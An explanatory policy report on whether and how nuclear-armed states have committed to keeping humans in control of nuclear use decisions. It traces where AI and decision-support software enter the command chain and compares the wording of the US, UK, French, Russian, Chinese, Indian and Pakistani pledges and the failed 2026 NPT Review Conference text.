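# Human Control of Nuclear Use Decisions: International Commitments and the Limits of Autonomous Weapons Agreements

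## How a nuclear use decision is made and where software enters it

Human control of nuclear use decisions is the principle that a person, not a machine, must decide whether a state uses nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States); the other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Since 2022 most of the nine have endorsed the principle in varying terms. Governments have also been discussing since 2014 whether to restrict autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The phrase "human control" is central to both discussions, but diplomats apply it to quite different machines in each.

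The American decision process is the best documented. The President alone can order nuclear use, under a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes different arrangements in India, where authority rests with a Political Council under the Prime Minister, advised by an Executive Council, and in Pakistan, where it rests with a National Command Authority, also under the Prime Minister. A promise that "a human" will decide can therefore refer to one person or to a committee.

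### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. They also describe its "always/never" requirement, under which the system must always carry out a launch that the President has ordered, whatever the conditions, and never allow a launch or detonation that the President has not ordered. A safeguard against accidental or unauthorized use can interfere with an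 ordered launch.

Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, which Saltini and colleagues call the entanglement problem. This matters for any rule about software because a program that a military buys for conventional operations can end up supplying information to a nuclear decision without anyone having labelled it nuclear.

### From detection to launch

The sequence starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, which then track it, according to Cortino and Murphy. Computers have been used in air defence since the 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, connected the centres that controlled American fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Missile-warning software still uses rules to identify a launch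 and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

People decide in advance how readily the warning system should raise an alert. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Newer orders may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detection, which means picking out a launch from background such as aurora or solar glare; discrimination, which means working out whether the missile threatens American interests; and notification of the command centres. Staff can adjust the balance between catching every launch and raising false reports, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept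 more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. The standard for warning of an attack on North America is far stricter, although the same satellites supply both kinds of warning.

Analysts then assess what the sensors have found. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates the data and draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The military calls this "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, validates the event and warns both governments. Machine learning is already used at this stage. Mishra and Reiner give the example of NORAD's Pathfinder tool, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that was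 previously held in separate systems. Saltini and colleagues expect AI also to tell real warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms.

Intelligence analysts also provide warning, days or weeks before any launch, by judging whether an adversary is preparing to attack. A 2025 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, assessed how well current AI systems could make such judgements about geopolitical events. The study concerns national security in general, not nuclear forces. Still, a leader who has heard for a week that an attack is likely will probably interpret a radar alert differently from one who has not.

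According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), if the assessment points to an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and the country's top military officers, who describe the possible attack and explain the available responses. These options reportedly come from a book of prepared war plans in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close to the President at all times. If time allows, the President can ask STRATCOM for an alternative. Officers who doubt that an order is legal can press for changes to it, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the President.

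Software enters these two steps through decision support systems, which give a human decision-maker warnings, assessments, forecasts or ranked options but do not themselves release a weapon. These systems combine sensor data, intelligence reports and communications so that commanders can compare courses of action. Saltini and colleagues discuss "adaptive targeting", in which AI would update and re-rank the list of targets as new information arrived, so the options presented to the President would partly reflect the software's ranking. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while people kept the final authority. His successor, Admiral Correll, has said that the first country to use AI fully and responsibly, in tasks from sensing to command, will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage",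 according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

After deciding to launch, the President authenticates the order by giving the Pentagon a personal code from a card known as the "biscuit", then sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Emergency action messages carry it to missile silos, bombers and submarines, through command aircraft if ground centres cannot operate. Saltini and colleagues think AI could also help here by routing messages through whatever links still work during an attack.

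Crews carry out the order, which reaches them through a chain of people whose job includes stopping a launch that nobody has properly authorised. No known arrangement lets a leader ignite a missile's engines by pressing a button, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review. Since the 1960s, coded devices called permissive action links have added a technical barrier to unauthorised use, as Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* AI could have more modest uses around the weapons themselves, such as predicting which parts of a missile will soon fail or working out a cruise missile's flight path before a conflict.

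### The time available

A long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half as long. If the President wants to launch before the warheads land, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the transmission of the order must all fit into that time. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

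A President does not have to meet that deadline. American submarines could survive a first strike, and the President may "ride out" an attack and respond afterwards, though nuclear weapons would by then have detonated on American soil. Critics of the prompt-launch option argue that simply having it could start a war by accident, since the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that a President can always wait for better information and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Leaders might have far longer to decide if a conventional war led to nuclear use or if the United States struck first. In those cases, intelligence assessments and planning tools would probably matter more than radar alerts.

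Faster software is attractive mainly because leaders have so few minutes to decide. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that AI could give decision-makers more time by detecting an attack sooner. Whether a leader would benefit depends on whether commanders used the extra time to check the warning or simply came to expect a quicker answer.

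### Rule-based software, machine learning and language models

Most computers in the nuclear enterprise run conventional programs. An engineer writes the instructions, and someone who doubts a result can, in principle, follow the path from input to output. A deterministic program also gives the same output every time for the same input. Nuclear planners have historically preferred systems with these properties, according to Mishra and Reiner.

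A machine-learning program, by contrast, learns from examples. During training, it adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture patterns in the examples. It then applies those values to new data. In an advanced system, nobody can work out from the parameters why the program produced a particular output. The program learns statistical associations, which may not hold in a situation unlike the examples. This makes the method hard to apply to nuclear attack because, as Su and colleagues point out, there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are machine-learning programs that learn from huge quantities of text. Unlike rule-based warning software, they can summarise intelligence reports or draft courses of action, but they carry over the biases of the text.

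It is uncertain how far the newer software has entered NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command are publicly known. Dumbacher, a former US official, writes that most current American upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital equipment and do not necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions are nuclear planning, the integration of intelligence data and early warning. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. They cite OpenAI's partnership with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and Anthropic's classified work with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate its Claude model. This evidence is thin, because a language model that helps with research in a weapons laboratory is little indication of what software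 a warning centre runs. However, the two accounts largely agree on where AI would mainly be used. Saltini and colleagues expect its primary roles to be in strategic warning and decision support, which, like Dumbacher's exceptions, come before the President's decision.

### In the loop, on the loop and fully automated

A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person approves the action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the Pentagon's 2012 version, which requires a human operator to select the targets and authorise the attack. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In fully automated operation, no person has either role.

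These definitions were developed for weapons, where the action in question is an attack on a target. A nuclear decision involves many actions, and the human's role can differ from one to the next. A warning program that waits for an operator to validate its alert has a human in the loop. A program that merges hundreds of data feeds and refreshes a display on its own has, at most, a human on the loop. Both programs can be in use while the President remains fully in the loop for the launch itself.

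*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical extreme case in which software alone turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. The leader still decides, so the arrangement technically keeps a human in the loop. But the leader has only the information the system provides, and people tend to accept a computer's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

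### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human intervening in those steps. The working definition in the Geneva talks is close to this. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards an area, where it finds a radar vehicle and strikes it. If the drone mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle, it can kill the passengers without anyone acting on the error. A program that warns a President that an attack is under way is decision support. It does not release weapons, so a false alert does harm only if people act on it.

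The debate on autonomous weapons developed around drones. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked that humans keep significant control over a weapon's "critical functions", which Su and colleagues describe as selecting and attacking targets. Regulation based on that test would cover drones but not the President's program, even though a mistake by the program could kill far more people.

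### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. In 2013 the group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. It argued that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Besides approving an attack, the person therefore has to understand what the weapon will do and in what surroundings, set limits on it, and answer for the result. Many governments have since described human control in similar terms. A 2024 United Nations report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists as elements of human control sufficient information about the weapon and its context, and the ability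 to restrict its targets, duration, area and scale of use, to change its mission and to switch it off.

A President with under ten minutes and a single machine-made assessment might well fail that standard while still counting as a human in the loop. States have not agreed to apply the standard to nuclear decisions, though. Their nuclear pledges use other language, some of which covers actions that inform a decision and some only the decision itself. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that no agreed definitions or limits exist for AI tools in nuclear operations, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets. This leaves open whether a promise about the final decision also governs the software that informs it.

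## What each nuclear-armed state has promised about human control

On 29 July 2022, three days before the NPT review conference opened in New York, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use (*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, 2022). Unlike most pledges by other nuclear-armed states, which concern only the decision itself, this one also covers the steps before it, where most of the new software is likely to go.

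The promise is one clause in a three-page working paper, a document in which governments set out their position before a conference, and it is not legally binding. The paper does not mention AI, so the clause applies as much to the rule-based warning programs of the 1980s as to machine learning. It opens with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", which means that the three governments were describing what they believed they already did and saw no need to change it. They offered it as one of nine measures that the conference might endorse. The same paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", and neither Russia nor China joined it. The clause remained a statement by three states because the conference ended without an agreed document, after Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball,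 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

### The wording of the three-power clause

"Executing" covers authenticating the order, sending it, and launching after a leader has decided. "Informing" adds nearly everything that happens before the decision, including distinguishing a launch from solar glare, judging whether the missile threatens the country, assessing an adversary's intentions, and drawing up a list of targets. A program that does any of these things is a decision support system, and on a plain reading the clause covers it.

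The word "critical" then excludes some of these actions, but the paper gives no test for which ones. A government could call an action critical only if a leader could not decide without it. A single infrared satellite might then not qualify, because American procedure is also to look for confirmation from another kind of sensor. A government could instead call an action critical if a mistake in it might change the decision. That would cover much more, including merging sensor data, ranking targets and perhaps summarizing an intelligence report. NORAD's Pathfinder tool might or might not count as critical.

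Each government decides for itself which actions are critical. The three did not publish a list or agree to consult one another about one, so Washington could require a person to check a step that London leaves to software, and both could consider the promise kept. The question has become more pressing as military use of AI has grown. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). If some of that analysis reaches the President in a crisis, either people control it closely enough to satisfy the clause or the government does not regard it as critical, but it is not clear from the commander's remark which is true.

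The phrase "human control and involvement" is also loose. Control suggests that a person can change or stop what the system does, while someone who only watches a screen could count as involved. The clause calls for both but sets no minimum for either, so an arrangement with a human on the loop might be enough.

In two neighbouring clauses, the three governments say that they maintain "persistent positive control" over their weapons to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations, and that they continue to put in place procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Time matters because a leader with an hour can ask how a computer reached its assessment. The governments do not say in the paper whether the few minutes before a prompt launch would be sufficient.

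### Earlier statements and the Nuclear Posture Review

The idea had come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up to study AI and defence. In 2021 the commission recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about the effect of AI on crisis stability. The proposed affirmation applied only to authorisation, and the commission predicted that AI would automate "some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" in combat. The Arms Control Association reads this forecast as covering nuclear as well as conventional operations.

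In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to ensure that, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It urged other nuclear states to promise the same. The strategy openly allows for AI somewhere in the nuclear system and reserves control to politicians, in practice the Prime Minister. A warning centre run entirely by software would not obviously break this promise. The paper that Britain signed a few weeks later therefore made a considerably broader commitment.

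The Biden administration made the three-power clause national policy in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what American nuclear weapons are for. The review kept the phrase about actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". That is stricter than involvement, although it is unclear how a person could approve each step of a program that continuously updates a map. The review also applied the requirement to decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Ending a nuclear war also depends on information, such as whether the other side has stopped firing, which software could get wrong as easily as it could miss a launch.

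The review has not been replaced, and the Pentagon's policy chief has said that the department will not update it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. A separate Nuclear Strategy Review is under way, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to revise its guidance on nuclear use to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. A President considering a limited strike in a regional war would probably rely less on missile warning and more on intelligence and planning tools, so the word "informing" would matter more.

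### Section 1638 and the bill that failed

Congress stated American policy on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual defence law, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons systems function, by affecting how crews validate messages from their commanders, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the policy sentence almost in full.

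All three concern the weapons or the carrying out of an order. The word "informing", which the executive branch used twice in 2022, is missing. A positive human action is a deliberate act that a person must perform before the next step can happen, such as a crew member authenticating a message. If software persuaded a President to give a mistaken order, every such action would still be required. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that worked with the congressional armed services committees on the text, supports this reading. It describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation.

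Some descriptions of the section make it sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy says it directs that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, but the sentence it quotes uses "should", not "must", and does not contain the words "meaningful human control". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) equates the section with what Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed in Lima a month earlier, but the two leaders spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the section covers carrying out that decision.

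The provision has little legal force. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* gives its official title, which begins "Sense of Congress", and a sense of Congress is an expression of opinion. A statement of policy shows officials what Congress wants and may influence the rules they write, but it does not forbid a particular act or cut off funding, and courts rarely enforce one. The policy sentence also does not define "compromise", so a Pentagon official who automated a step in the chain could argue that doing so had not compromised the principle.

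An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead have barred the government from spending federal money on using an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced it in April 2023. Auditors can check compliance with a spending ban, and officials who ignore one risk breaking federal budget law. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It was narrower than the 2022 clause because it dealt only with autonomous weapons, so it probably would not have covered a program that only warned the President or ranked targets for a person to choose from.

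The next year's defence act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption. Others require the Pentagon to write standards, and one creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to formulate department policy. The committee could set rules for software in nuclear command, but its task covers AI across the whole department.

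### The national reports of 2026

The 2010 NPT review conference decided that the five nuclear-weapon states should report to later review conferences on what they have done towards disarmament. Before and during the 2026 conference, which began in New York on 27 April, three of them used these reports to restate or revise their positions on human control.

In the American report, published in May, the Trump administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases. According to the Arms Control Association, the commitment covers "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use and reaffirms existing policy. The wording is close to that of the Nuclear Posture Review but omits the phrase "all actions critical to".

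| American text | Human role | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Three-power paper, August 2022 | "control and involvement" | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for decisions to start and to end nuclear use |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "Positive human actions" | Carrying out the President's decisions |
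| National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" | "Informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Dropping "critical" could make the promise wider or narrower. Officials could no longer exempt a step by calling it minor, so a person would have to be in the loop for everything that informs the President. But the older text required a human for each critical action, while the new one requires a human for "informing" as a whole. One officer who validates the final assessment might satisfy that requirement, however many automated steps came before. The administration has not explained the change, and the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

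The administration kept the word "informing" despite its hostility to international rules on AI. In 2025 the United States told a UN meeting that it opposed any move by international bodies towards "centralized control and global governance over AI". A national report is consistent with that position, because Washington can rewrite it without anyone else's agreement.

France did not change its August 2022 commitment. Its report covering 2022 to 2026, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*, refers back to that commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France thus kept the words "informing" and "critical" without explaining either.

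Russia's report notes that the President decides on nuclear use, then states that Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the top military and political leadership. It calls this approach "an absolute constant" in the face of technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026), a newsletter post that quotes the English text, reports no known earlier Russian statement of this kind and calls this one encouraging.

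The Russian formula is hard to compare with the Western one. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than any phrase in the American texts and could cover everything from early warning to storage. But "decisive" involvement would allow machines to do a great deal as long as people make the final decision. Russia also avoided the term "human control" for nuclear decisions themselves. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it had accepted human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint, but objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Its own report later used "involvement" and "judgment", which international law does not define either.

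China and the United States jointly stated in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. On nuclear risk, China says publicly that no measure can apply to every nuclear state because their forces and circumstances differ too much, according to an official text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

### The 2026 Review Conference

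A common pledge on human control seemed possible when the conference opened. All five nuclear-weapon states had by then said something about the subject, and the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition (a six-state group campaigning for disarmament) and Brazil had asked in their working papers for language on it. The strategicsimplicity newsletter expressed hope that Russia's new sentence might make human control an area of agreement.

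Rev. 2, an early draft of the final document, called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May, a day before the conference ended, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated Rev. 3, which dropped both passages. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" replaced them. Rev. 3 also asked the nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures" on risk and noted that no measure would suit everyone, which resembles the Chinese position.

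Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, blames Russia, writing that it alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. If so, Russia made the promise in its own report and blocked a similar one in a collective text within the same few weeks. The two positions are compatible if Russia objects less to the principle than to having other states define it. Flatoff and Kimball blame all five nuclear-weapon states, which they say worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, but they do not single out the passage on AI.

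The conference reached no agreement on AI because it adopted no final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI among the dangers that states had failed to address together. The immediate cause of the deadlock was a dispute over Iran, not AI. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", Iran refused to accept it, and Viet decided not to put the text forward.

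Because the document failed, the other parties also lost a chance to ask questions. Rev. 3 would have given each nuclear-weapon state a session at future review conferences where other governments could discuss its national report, and a UN office would have collected questions in advance. A diplomat could have asked the American delegation why "critical" had disappeared, or asked Russia what "decisive" meant. Rauf reports that the last draft moved these discussions from open to private meetings. The United States did hold a voluntary side event on its report during the conference, but a government that organises its own event can choose which questions to answer. The next preparatory meeting is due in 2028.

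### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are outside the NPT and do not report to its conferences. India set out its position on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. In the official text (India, 2026), it acknowledges that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and adds that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The Arms Control Association, however, quotes the speaker, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons might include putting forces on alert or moving warheads, while the official text covers only the decision to use them. Misri may have departed from his script. Until India clarifies its position, the official text is safer to rely on.

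Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, interprets the statement as expressing a conviction that human judgement must stay at the core of nuclear decision-making. This goes a little beyond the text, because India called human judgement and oversight essential in military AI only in a general passage about responsible use and the laws of war. On nuclear weapons, India specified who decides but not who or what prepares the decision. It also warned against stigmatising new technologies, so it probably does not want to rule out AI in warning or planning.

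Pakistan has endorsed the principle in stronger language. Its submission to the UN on military AI noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. None of the American, British, French or Russian pledges uses the word "meaningful". If Pakistan intends the word in the campaigners' sense, a leader who approves a machine's recommendation without understanding it would not be in control, and the quality of the information behind the decision would matter, even though the quoted phrase mentions only decisions. However, supporting a principle and urging it on others is weaker than stating what one's own forces will do. Pakistan has also endorsed the declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, which repeats the three-power clause almost word for word,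 and so has accepted its reference to "informing".

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association's survey of national positions, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so a promise about who would decide to use them would amount to admitting that it has them.

North Korea's published law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un, as head of state, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, which is human control in the simplest sense. But it also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with the leadership, in which case people would still carry out a launch that Kim had decided on in advance. However, the law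 does not rule out an automated system. North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose published rules promise automatic retaliation.

### Whether an outsider could detect a breach

The pledges about the final decision are the simplest to understand, but outsiders would have little hope of checking them. Letting software authorise a nuclear strike would break India's promise and violate Britain's June 2022 strategy. Other governments would detect the missile, but they could not tell from its flight who or what had ordered it. Useful evidence would have to come before the launch, for example from a defector or a leaked design showing that a state had built a system able to launch without a human order.

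Compliance with Section 1638 is somewhat easier to check, at least for Americans. Positive human actions are physical steps in a written procedure, and members of the armed services committees, unlike foreign governments, can ask in a classified hearing whether a crew still performs them. But Congress would also have to decide whether a changed procedure "compromised" the principle, and the law provides no standard for deciding that.

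Promises about "informing" cover the most and are the hardest to verify. A breach would involve software settings and staff procedures, such as whether an operator validates each alert or sees only those a program has already filtered. Outsiders occasionally obtain documents describing such procedures, such as the 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning that Hayes examined. Even a current document showing an automated step would not prove a breach of the three-power clause, because the government could reply that the step was not critical. The 2026 American report removes that defence, though officials could still point to a human elsewhere in the process.

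It is unclear what would break Russia's pledge, since almost any arrangement in which the President gives the order could count as "decisive" human involvement. Moscow also discourages closer inspection, stating in its report that Russia "does not view transparency in terms of absolute values or universally applicable templates". In the 2022 paper, the Western states promised more openness about nuclear policy, doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans, but none of this need reveal how a warning program works. France has since stopped publishing even an upper limit for the size of its arsenal, according to strategicsimplicity.

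Pakistan's statement endorses the principle of human control but describes no specific practice that could be checked. Kimball (2026) argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the commitments lack any means of holding governments to account, and that nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained discussions on how each would put the principle into practice. In September he urged President Trump and President Xi to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems. On 19 November the two leaders and President Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and its account of the meeting does not mention AI.

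## The November 2024 statement by the United States and China

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They met for 90 minutes in Lima, alongside a summit of Pacific economies, two months before Biden left office. China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Each government included the sentence in its own account of the meeting, but the presidents did not sign a joint document, and neither account included a plan for carrying out the commitment.

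### From Woodside to Lima

American officials had begun with a broader idea. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Such a rule could have covered much of the warning and communications software that the Lima sentence leaves out.

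Expectations were high before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. One expert told Breaking Defense that nobody wanted AI to control nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The presidents agreed only that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they set up no formal talks on nuclear command. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

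On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises (The Japan Times, 2024). The expert talks took place in Geneva twelve days later. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) does not mention nuclear weapons. It lists officials from the White House, two American departments and six Chinese government and party bodies, but nobody from either country's defence ministry or armed forces. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls,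 according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

That summer Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation, said that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should agree to this. The White House disclosed that China had refused to do so, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China had told the United Nations that nuclear weapons should never be used in war and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but it avoided directly addressing nuclear decisions. In September it also declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI.

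### Reasons for China's reluctance

The general reason Chinese officials gave for avoiding nuclear talks was that China and the United States should first stabilise their political relationship, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024). *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in July 2024 China ended separate talks with Washington on nuclear risk reduction, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

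The other explanations come from American officials and analysts and are partly guesswork. The United States had already promised human control on its own, so it would have given up nothing new in a joint commitment. Lawfare suggests this may have made the offer less attractive to Beijing. The article also raises the possibility of "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Sullivan has said that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

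The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* links this distrust to history. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while China has never been through a comparable scare with a rival. China also had to consider Russia. Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would visibly separate China's position from its partner's.

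None of this explains why Xi agreed in November. When reporters in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan referred them to Beijing and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). Donald Trump had just won the American election, and Xi told Biden that he wanted a smooth transition. Xi may have seen a modest agreement with a departing president as an easy way to show goodwill, but this is conjecture.

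### The two governments' accounts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, a spokesperson followed with *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table compares the passages on AI in these two Chinese accounts with the one in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

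| Subject | American readout | First Chinese account | Second Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI talks | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Omitted from the AI passage | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | The presidents "stressed" the need for human control | The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control |
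| Military AI | "consider carefully the potential risks"; develop it prudently and responsibly | Omitted | "seriously consider potential risks"; develop it prudently and responsibly |

All three use the same English wording for the nuclear sentence after the opening verb. This suggests that the two sides negotiated it closely, whereas they worded the passages on AI risk and military AI more loosely. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, since the ministry used both within a few hours.

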